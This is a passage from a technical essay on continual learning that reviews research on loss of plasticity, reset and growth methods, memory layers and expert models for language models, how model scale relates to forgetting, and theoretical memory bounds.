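Freezing weights protects old knowledge but makes new learning harder. A network can become a poor learner even when nothing protects its old weights. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, a network that simply kept training learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh one. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training.

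Loss of plasticity means that earlier training makes new tasks harder for a network to learn, whereas forgetting means that learning new tasks makes it worse at old ones. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls loss of plasticity forward interference. It can happen even when the network isn't required to retain anything.

A single unit can show how learning one task can prevent learning the next. A ReLU, a type of unit common in image networks, outputs max(0, wx), which is zero whenever wx is negative. In this example, all inputs are positive, the weight starts at 1, and task A is to output 0 for an input of 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1.5, one step of gradient descent moves the weight to −0.5. The output is now 0, so the unit has learned task A perfectly. Task B is to output 1 for the same input. Small changes to the weight no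 longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the weight never moves again. A fresh unit with a weight of 0.5 would get within 0.1 of the right answer for task B in three steps.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether ordinary networks become less able to learn when trained for much longer than usual. Their main test paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make a long series of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a small image network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

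The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their performance had dropped close to or below that of a linear model, which has no hidden layers, at every step size tested.

In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on five classes of CIFAR-100, then on ten, and so on up to 100. They kept all the old classes in the training data so that forgetting would not affect the results. At each stage, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the continually trained network fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

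They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Both stability and plasticity failed, because the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

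Loss of plasticity takes time to appear. Dohare and colleagues expect it to matter little when a network learns only a few tasks, as when a company trains a large model once and then adapts it to a smaller dataset.

### Does scale solve it?

The essay on continual learning argues that the problem is less severe in modern language models. Layer normalisation (which rescales the signals in each layer) and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) reduce it, and larger models have less interference. Some researchers think artificially sharp boundaries between tasks cause the problem. Language models are also trained in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage ruined the next.

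Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models stay able to learn, using models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. The models already used layer normalisation and weight decay. Each one trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

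Extra rounds at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The 5-million-weight model declined straight after the first round, and the 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The number of language tasks before the decline began followed a power law,

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where P is the number of weights. This gives about 54 tasks for 100 million weights and 360 for a billion, so a model ten times larger lasts only 6.7 times longer. The billion-weight figure lies outside the tested range, though it is close to where an earlier study of that size found that longer training made models harder to fine-tune.

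Sharp task boundaries cannot be the whole cause either, because three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training. The largest of the three took longer to lose it. The effect was fairly small compared with the differences between languages, so this is evidence of a slow decline rather than the collapse that Dohare and colleagues saw.

Vision transformers are affected too. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* that stacked attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image, become more unstable, while the feed-forward layers between them deteriorate even more.

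### What goes wrong inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany loss of plasticity. The first is that units go silent, as in the example above. On a series of 800 digit tasks with shuffled pixels, up to 25% of the units went silent. All the inputs were positive, so a silent unit in the first layer could never recover.

Weights also grow, and large weights can make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the step size has to be small enough for the sharper direction. Reducing the error a hundredfold in the shallower direction then takes more than 200 steps.

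Finally, the hidden representation collapses to fewer dimensions. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. It takes the singular values of a layer's activity, which describe how strongly the activity varies in each independent direction, and divides them by their sum to get shares p:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so most of the layer is redundant. Each new task then starts from the narrow solution to the previous one.

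Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain mathematically why gradient descent doesn't free frozen or cloned units by itself. Frozen units receive no gradient. Cloned units, which have identical incoming and outgoing weights, receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit. The paper also shows that the compression that helps a network generalise on fixed data pushes it towards these traps. The low-dimensional codes of rich learning may therefore make later learning harder when the tasks keep changing.

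Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that most of the useful directions of curvature in the loss vanish before a network fails on a new task. Gradient descent then has few directions in which it can make progress.

None of these changes fully explains plasticity loss. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse in Dohare and colleagues' tests without changing any of their three measures much. Of the three language models that the researchers examined most closely, the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, but its share of nearly silent units stopped rising after the fifth round. The 106-million-weight model kept getting worse while its average weight shrank.

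### Replacing a few units at a time

Since a fresh network learns well, one remedy is to keep a small part of the network fresh. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, does this after every ordinary training step:

1. It updates a running score for each hidden unit. The score is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
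2. It sets aside units that are too young to judge, for example those with fewer than 1,000 updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units, such as one in 100,000, to a running count of replacements due.
4. When the count passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 scores 0.15, so removing it changes little. In a layer of 512 units, these settings replace about one unit every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. These weights still receive a gradient, and once they change, the incoming weights start to learn too. If the incoming weights also started at zero, neither set would ever change.

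On the two-class ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation kept its performance for at least 5,000 tasks. By then it reached its best accuracy on a new task in about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. It also removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. In the robot tests, it also needed a small amount of weight decay, without which its results were very sensitive to the settings.

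Weight decay alone also worked in several tests, as did Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds a little noise, but both worked only within a narrow range of settings. Their success is in tension with the penalties described earlier, because elastic weight consolidation holds weights near their old values and so preserves any weight growth that has already happened.

Other papers vary what gets replaced. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* resets a unit when its firing rate collapses. It argues theoretically that resets are necessary, using the case of a single ReLU unit trained on targets picked by an adversary. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compares reinitializing individual weights to reinitializing whole units.

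Continual backpropagation protects the ability to learn but not old knowledge. It scores units on current data, so a unit that mattered for an old task but is idle now gets a low score. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh, 2025) tested it on the same ImageNet tasks and found that it retained the ten most recent tasks but forgot older ones. Generative replay remembered early tasks well but lost plasticity almost as fast as plain training. Its memory for tasks then declined too, because it had learned the later ones badly.

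Künzel and colleagues propose two small changes instead. One is an activation function that is flat only between −3 and 0 and slopes again below −3, so that units pushed far below zero still receive a gradient. The other gradually reduces the training signal to early layers as tasks accumulate. The combination learned new tasks about as well as continual backpropagation, and its accuracy on the previous ten tasks improved as training went on. They did not measure this method's accuracy on older tasks, so it is unclear how long the network retains them.

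### Resetting without starting over

Resetting a whole network restores plasticity but throws away everything it has learned. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the reset that changes the weights least. For each weight matrix W, their method finds a new matrix that solves

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W - \widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^{\top}\widetilde W = I$$

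The first part adds up the squared changes to all the weights. The constraint requires the columns to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another, so that no direction dominates and none fades away. Han and colleagues prove that approaching this condition limits the sharpest curvature of the loss, keeps the effective rank up and evens out the activity of the units, which addresses all three of the changes that Dohare and colleagues observed. The exact solution is

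$$\widetilde W = W\,(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$$

Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −0.1. The solution changes these factors to 1 and −1, which makes the weak second signal as strong as the first. It also keeps the signs the network learned, which a random reset would lose.

In practice, FIRE approximates this by scaling the matrix down and repeating the step

$$X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,X X^{\top} X$$

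usually five times. In the example, five steps give factors of about 1 and −0.37, so FIRE stops well short of the exact solution, but the imbalance falls from 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. FIRE runs after training on one batch of data and before the next arrives, and adds less than 1% to training time.

Han and colleagues tested FIRE on image networks that started with 10% of the data and then received the rest, all at once or in stages. FIRE beat the other methods on two of the three combinations of network and dataset. On the third, which used a small vision transformer, a competing reset that uses the data to decide how far to shrink each weight did better when the rest of the data came at once. In a language model of about 100 million weights, FIRE worked well even after excessive training on the first dataset, while a full reset did worse than no reset at all. In three Atari games, FIRE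 beat Shrink and Perturb and matched or beat a full reset.

These results are about learning new data rather than retaining old knowledge, because the networks could still train on the old data. Han and colleagues say that stability in this setting mostly means reusing old features to learn faster. Without the old data, FIRE might do real damage. In the example above, it changes the output for the input (0, 1) from −0.1 to −0.37 without any training, and that change then has to be corrected.

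### Growing new parts

Growing a network adds new units without removing any. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) lets a network add units, layers, inputs and attention heads at any point, and freezes no weights. Each addition starts with no effect, for example because its outgoing weights are zero, so the network computes the same function immediately after growing as it did before. The contribution of LoRA adapters starts at zero for the same reason.

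The system grows and trains a working copy of the network, and adopts it only if it scores higher than the current version on recent labelled data kept out of training. Xie argues that this test can replace freezing as the source of stability. But the test protects only what the recent data cover, so a copy that has forgotten an old task can still pass if that task no longer appears in the data.

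Xie's measurements confirm that additions do not change the network's function at the moment they are inserted. With equal numbers of weights, the system matched or beat elastic weight consolidation on learning and retention together in three of four task sequences. In the fourth, elastic weight consolidation learned new tasks better. On standard benchmarks, the system remained able to learn throughout long task sequences and recovered old skills when it could review them.

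The case for growth itself is weaker. Xie conjectures that a fixed structure chosen to suit the first data permanently limits what a network can learn later. Several preregistered predictions about the benefits of growth failed or were tested in conditions where capacity was not the bottleneck. The system also could not predict whether a new part would help, so it had to add the part and test it. Xie did not compare the system with progressive networks or frozen adapters, so the results cannot show whether governed growth is better than freezing.

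### Does freezing and adding solve both halves?

Freezing old modules preserves their skills, and adding new ones provides fresh weights for learning, but a new module still cannot learn a task if its inputs lack the information the task requires. Suppose a frozen layer passes the new module only the sum of two inputs, and the task is to output 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The module receives 1 in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart, however large it is.

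A frozen layer with many inactive units causes a similar problem. In the 106-million-weight language model, nearly 80% of the units in one layer had almost no activity on Vietnamese text. A new module that read only from that layer would get nearly all its information from the rest. An adapter inside the layer could activate some of the inactive units by changing their inputs, but its rank limits the number of directions in which it can change them. A progressive network avoids the problem by giving each new column its own path from the raw input, but this makes the network larger.

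Earlier training can also help a network learn. ResNet-18 did better than a fresh network for the first 40 classes because the features it learned early were useful for later classes. Freezing the base while its features are still varied would preserve that advantage, but freezing it after a long decline would make the damage permanent.

New modules can also lose plasticity, so expansion may only defer the problem, as Künzel and colleagues warn. A module that learns one task and then freezes has little time to decline, but one that keeps learning from a stream of data is still at risk. Suppose a language model is split into ten equal modules, each trained on a tenth of the text. If the power law above applied to modules, each would last for 6.7 times less training than the whole model but receive ten times less, so the system would last only about 1.5 times longer. The law comes from whole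 models, so this is a rough guide at best.

Adding weights to a network that has already lost some of its ability to learn does not always help. In Han and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, Plasticity Injection, which adds weights partway through training, did poorly on both Atari games and simulated humanoid robots. FIRE did well on both without adding any.

The remaining constraint is space. PackNet has fewer free weights after every task, and Dohare and colleagues note that adding a subnetwork for each task puts no upper limit on memory use. Continual backpropagation keeps the network the same size by reusing units that are idle now, including those that held old skills. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that tracks which units were useful in the past. This would protect old skills, but if every task reserved some units, a fixed-size network would eventually have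 none left to replace.

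## Do structural designs work in language models?

Language models are a harder test for structural methods than small image networks, because they have to preserve what they learned from a huge body of text. Nobody can divide that knowledge into a list of tasks, each with its own mask or adapter. Designers have instead tried to isolate single facts, broad skills and the paths that words take through the network.

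### A lookup table inside the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word on its own. A memory layer replaces the feed-forward network with a lookup table. Every slot in the table has a key and a value, both of which are lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query q, finds the slots I whose keys match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values:

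$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put such a table into one of the 22 layers of a model with 1.3 billion weights. The table had a million slots with 1,024 numbers each, and each token used only 32 slots in each of four parallel lookups. The values alone came to about a billion weights, 20 times as many as in the network they replaced. Lin and colleagues compare the table to a mixture-of-experts layer with very many tiny experts.

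The table does not prevent forgetting by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new text used, the model still lost old abilities, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore train only the slots that the new text uses often and old text rarely uses. The score for slot i comes from a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

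$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n(i) + 1}$$

Here c(i) is how often the current batch of text uses slot i, B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use the slot at all.

Suppose the batch makes 10,000 lookups. One slot accounts for 100 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 background batches also use it, so it scores 0.01 × log(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 20 lookups, but only nine background batches use it, so it scores 0.002 × log(1001/10), or about 0.009, more than 900 times as much. The method trains the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

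Like elastic weight consolidation, this method measures which parts of the model matter for the old data. But it freezes the important slots completely. It doesn't require task boundaries, or the old text once the counts are made. The counts never change, so they protect knowledge from before fine-tuning but not facts learned since.

### Learning a thousand facts

Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements and trained the model on one fact at a time, using many paraphrases of each. With the memory layer, they trained only 500 slots at each step. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, by 71% with LoRA adapters, and by 11% with the memory layer. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the memory layer as with the other two methods.

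The percentages make the difference look larger than it was. The ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so an 89% fall was a loss of about 0.12. Training on one fact at a time is also unusually harsh. When the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, rewritten in many ways, full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better on the new material, though they still forgot more than the memory layer.

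Part of the gap came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The memory layer used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. When all the methods used AdamW, the memory layer still forgot less than the others, but more than it did with gradient descent. When LoRA used gradient descent, the run that learned the most scored 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. It lost about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, compared with 71% under AdamW, but learned less than the memory layer, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

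Choosing the right slots mattered most when few were trainable. With 500 trainable slots, the model learned a similar amount but forgot more when slots were ranked only by how often it used them on the new text. With 50, this ranking made it learn less and forget more. The model also forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues took the background counts from the trivia questions themselves.

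It is unclear how many facts the table could hold. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts could change up to half of the million slots. Many of those choices must overlap, but a much longer series would still have to reuse slots that hold earlier facts. The experiments also cover only factual knowledge, which a model could instead look up in documents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and name reasoning and coding as the next things to test.

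### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues used a model that had a memory layer from the start of pretraining. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights. They replaced the feed-forward networks in three layers with untrained memory tables. This damaged the model, so they trained the new tables on general conversations until it recovered, and then began teaching it new facts.

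They also tried a second way to score slots:

$$\text{score}(i) = p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{b(i)}$$

where p(i) is the slot's share of the lookups in the current batch and b(i) is its share of background use. Both formulas favour slots that old text rarely uses, but this one gives extra weight to slots that the new text uses heavily. Neither was better overall. The original score preserved old abilities better when the model learned from trivia questions, and the new one did better on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

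Both versions learned faster than full fine-tuning, and their performance on a set of mathematics problems fell less. The evidence is weaker than in the first study, because Goyal and colleagues did not compare the method with LoRA, and full fine-tuning learned little in the time allowed. The experiment does show that a memory layer can be added to a model after pretraining, though this requires a repair stage.

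### Experts for whole skills

BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) separates broad skills instead of facts. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a model of 7 billion weights already trained to chat and follow instructions. They wanted to add mathematics, coding, tool use (calling other programs) and safety, which includes refusing harmful requests.

BAR turns the model into a mixture-of-experts model in three stages:

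1. It trains a separate expert for each skill next to a frozen "anchor" expert, which is the original feed-forward network. The mathematics and code experts go through mid-training (more pretraining on text from their field), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The tool-use and safety experts only need the fine-tuning.
2. It puts the anchor and the four new experts side by side in each layer. Training may have changed the layers that all experts share, such as attention, so BAR averages the different versions.
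3. It trains a small router on 5% of the fine-tuning data, with everything else frozen.

Earlier methods of this kind were designed for pretraining. Branch-Train-MiX trains complete models separately and then combines them behind a router. FlexOlmo keeps the original model and freezes all the shared layers while each expert trains. The table compares BAR with several alternatives. The overall score is the average of seven categories, and the two missing from the table, knowledge and reasoning, changed little under BAR:

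| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued training on the new skills | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
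| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

BAR beat retraining without mid-training, but this comparison favours BAR because its mathematics and code experts had mid-training. Full retraining is the fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR. Most of the difference came from code, where BAR was almost 10 points behind.

Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety from later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. BAR scored highest on safety, but only by 1.2 to 3.6 points over the retrained models.

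The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 even though the anchor expert was frozen. Every model with just the anchor and one new expert had dropped to between 38 and 43, so merging all five is not the main cause. The score probably fell because the output now blends the anchor with the new expert, and because the anchor's inputs change when the shared layers do. The retrained models also lost chat ability, but only about half as much.

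Much of the stability came from replay. During fine-tuning, each expert's data included some of the general examples used to train the original model. Without them, the mathematics model scored 15.7 on chat instead of 40.9, and the safety model scored 19.8 instead of 38.1.

### Where freezing failed

Morrison and colleagues first tried freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does. The tool-use expert then scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 scored by a model without tool training. When they unfroze the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, the expert scored 46.4. Tool use introduces special tokens that mark a call to another program, and an expert cannot learn to use them if the layers that represent them never change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made no progress with the shared layers frozen.

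Branch-Train-MiX, which trained its five models separately with no shared layers, had a different problem. It did best on mathematics and tool use but poorly on code and knowledge, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to the models drifting too far apart to combine well. Averaging the weights of separately trained models without a router produced an almost useless model, with an overall score of 6.5, when those models had been through mid-training.

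### Cheaper to update, dearer to run

BAR's clearest advantage is that later changes require less training. Adding a skill means training one expert and the router, whereas retraining and full replay both have to go through every earlier skill again. Replacing an early version of the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than 2 points.

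Running the model takes more memory and computation, however, because it stores five experts in every layer and needs nearly all of them for each token. With four active experts the overall score was 48.2, but with three it was 36.8, and the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. With one active expert, the mathematics score was 12.2, worse than the original model's. The router may be choosing the wrong expert, or the experts may depend on one another because each trained alongside the anchor. BAR therefore has the modularity of a mixture of experts without most of the usual saving in computation.

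Replacing the anchor is also expensive, since all the other experts then have to train again.

### Separate paths for attention

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, every token passes through the same attention weights, so training on new text can change them. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) introduced NESTOR, which separates attention too. Each block of layers has eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. One router sends each token to some of the columns, and another within each column picks the experts. Tokens attend only to others in the same column. A token uses three columns in the first block and all eight in the last.

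Researchers compared NESTOR with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The three had similar losses after pretraining. The researchers then trained each model on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German, starting from the same checkpoint each time. They froze the routers but kept training the experts and attention weights, so this was not parameter isolation. Even with a frozen router, a token can move to another column because its representation changes.

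They repeated the test with a quarter of the training tokens drawn from the original pretraining text. Learning in the table is the fall in loss on the new text, and forgetting is the rise in loss on the old text, both averaged over the four kinds of text:

| Model | Weights used per token | Weights stored | Learning | Forgetting | Learning with replay | Forgetting with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
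| NESTOR | about 0.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 0.732 | 0.254 | 0.687 | 0.073 |
| Mixture of experts | about 0.5 billion | 2.4 billion | 0.734 | 0.261 | 0.687 | 0.076 |
| Dense | about 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.735 | 0.316 | 0.696 | 0.087 |

A rise of 0.254 in the loss means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token fell by about 22% on average.

NESTOR forgot 3% less than the ordinary mixture of experts, and the dense model forgot 21% more. NESTOR's advantage appeared for all four kinds of text, but it is doubtful because it is small, each test had only one run, and the gap on code was just 0.002. The dense model's disadvantage is larger, but it also stored less than half as many weights as the sparse models, which may partly explain why it forgot more.

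Replay mattered far more than the network design. It cut forgetting by about 70% in all three models and reduced learning by only about 6%. A dense model with replay forgot about a third as much as NESTOR did without it. German text caused almost four times as much forgetting as mathematics, a bigger difference than the choice of network made.

Chu and colleagues explain NESTOR's advantage with a simplified one-layer model. If the new text uses only one column, training cannot change the others, so the model forgets nothing that depends on them. An ordinary mixture of experts can still forget, because training on new text changes its shared attention weights. The columns in the real network are much less separate, since each token uses at least three of the eight.

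Such a network can be worth using for its efficiency even if it hardly reduces forgetting. Chu and colleagues estimate that an ordinary mixture of experts needs 1.13 to 1.29 times as much computation as NESTOR to reach the same pretraining loss.

### Do larger models forget less?

If large pretrained models forget little anyway, they need less structural protection. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that both pretraining and scale reduce interference, and that pretraining helps larger models more. Several studies support this view. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which pretrained models forgot less as they grew, possibly because their internal representations became closer to being at right angles to one another.

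Pretraining helps less when the new tasks are diverse. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that a pretrained ResNet-18 forgot only about 7 points on a sequence of similar photograph tasks, but more on a varied one. Even so, pretrained networks forgot much less than randomly initialised ones.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) explains why size might help. In its simplified setting, a model has room for a limited number of features and keeps the most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. Suppose task A makes up 95% of the data and task B 5%, and the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A's first four features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and B's first scores 0.05. A model with room for four features uses them all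 for A and learns nothing about B, although it could easily represent B. A model with room for five would also learn B's first feature.

Huang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on data in which a rare task appeared at long intervals. The small models learned a little each time but forgot it before the task appeared again. Larger models retained more, so their learning accumulated. A larger model has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce only weak gradients, which interfere less with what it has learned about the rare ones. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights showed the same pattern.

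### When a model is full

A large model has an advantage only if it has spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, estimate that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can store only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained one such model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes to each model's predictions on text it had generated. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second was nearly full and could improve at Spanish only by losing some English.

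Among models that started with the same pretraining loss and learned the new text equally well, larger ones forgot less. Small models built for low running costs can be trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, according to Marek and colleagues, so limited capacity may affect real systems.

Making a model larger does not stop early training from harming later learning if the training data grow with it. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that this harm almost vanished as simple image networks grew. It remained in language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, because the larger models also got more data. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. The latter had seen more English in total, which may account for part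 of the gap, although Harwani and Zheng found that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off.

Their remedy resembles replay in reverse, replacing 30% of the training batches with a small sample of the text from later in training. In the billion-weight models, this improved performance on English and lowered the average loss over both kinds of text.

### Conflicting results in fine-tuning

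The evidence on model size is much less consistent when a finished model trains on a narrow new dataset. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights forgot much less than the version with half a billion. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that bigger models forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights had the same trade-off between learning a science task and keeping old abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, but smaller models got clearly worse at citing sources.

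Researchers even disagree about what one earlier study found. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a paper by Luo and colleagues as evidence that forgetting increases with model size, while *RL's Razor* cites the same paper as evidence that it decreases.

The type of training may explain some of the conflict. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* suggests that larger models forget less when they train on large datasets, as in continued pretraining, but not in fine-tuning. The studies also control for different things. Marek and colleagues matched models on their starting loss and on how much they learned. Without this matching, a larger model often has more ability to lose.

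How much a model forgets depends on how it was pretrained as well as on its size. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested a training method that favours weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. The resulting models had pretraining losses similar to or worse than those of ordinary models, but they forgot less for the same amount of new learning. The benefit did not shrink in larger models.

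Some apparent forgetting may also be shallow. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules but could still interpret those rules in the input. That ability faded only after much longer fine-tuning. Testing only what a model writes can therefore exaggerate the loss.

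### Replay without stored data

Structural methods are attractive partly because they don't need the old training data, but language models can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, only the marker that opens a text. It wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, including article openings and computer code. They then taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes to its predictions on such passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and worked as well as using real pretraining text from a substitute dataset.

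In a separate test on a model of 205 million weights, LoRA learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Penalising changes in the model's output on old text, whether real or generated by the model, reduced forgetting the most. For a given pretraining loss, larger models forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting by much more than size did. Most of these experiments involved only one new task, and Marek and colleagues warn that a long series of tasks could bring other problems, such as loss of plasticity.

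## What has been proved about the trade-off?

In several of the language-model experiments, replaying old text reduced forgetting far more than changing the network's structure did. Old data is hard to replace in theory too, because on the hardest problems a learner that sees each task only once and must forget none of them needs about as much memory as storing training examples from every task would take.

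### A limit on memory

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved this for a learner that is given k tasks one after another. During each task, it can draw unlimited examples with yes-or-no labels. Afterwards it keeps only what fits in its memory, including its weights, masks and stored examples. At the end it must produce, 99% of the time, a single function that is wrong on at most a share ε of the examples from each task. Some function in a known class fits every task perfectly, so the tasks never contradict one another.

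The answer depends on how rich that class is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A rule that answers "yes" above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. It can give a single number either label, but it can never answer "yes" for 3 and "no" for 5. For neural networks, d is a rough stand-in for the number of weights. If each example takes b bits, b is not too small and ε is at most 0.01, there are classes for which every learner needs at least

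$$\text{memory} \ge C\,\frac{kdb}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, where C is a fixed positive constant.

A simple learner comes close to this limit. It stores about d/ε examples from each task and fits one function to all of them at the end, which takes kdb/ε bits, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, no method can use much less memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that a learner essentially needs a new device for each task.

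### Alice, Bob and Charlie

The proof turns learning into a problem of passing messages. Alice has the first k tasks, Bob has the last one, and Charlie has a single test example. Alice trains the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob. Bob trains it further on his task and sends the updated memory to Charlie, who uses it to label the example. If a learner with little memory existed, short messages would always be enough to label the example, so the proof needs tasks for which they are not.

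In a simplified version, a table has k rows and d columns, and each cell holds a box of kd numbered balls. Each of Alice's tasks covers one row and labels one ball "yes" in each of that row's boxes. Bob's task covers one random row and labels half of the other balls "no" in each of that row's boxes. Charlie gets a ball from one of Bob's boxes and has to label it.

Alice does not know which row Bob will get, so her message has to cover all kd boxes. If she sends far fewer than kd bits, Bob learns almost nothing about her ball in the box that matters. He then has to describe his own kd/2 balls to Charlie, which also takes on the order of kd bits. The full proof uses points and lines instead of balls to obtain the factor b.

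Charlie is included to stop Bob from looking up answers in his own data. Without Charlie, Alice could send Bob a function that fits her tasks, which takes only about db bits. Bob could then answer from his own data where he had some and from Alice's function elsewhere. This combined function would make no mistakes, but it would need all of Bob's data, which the learner cannot keep.

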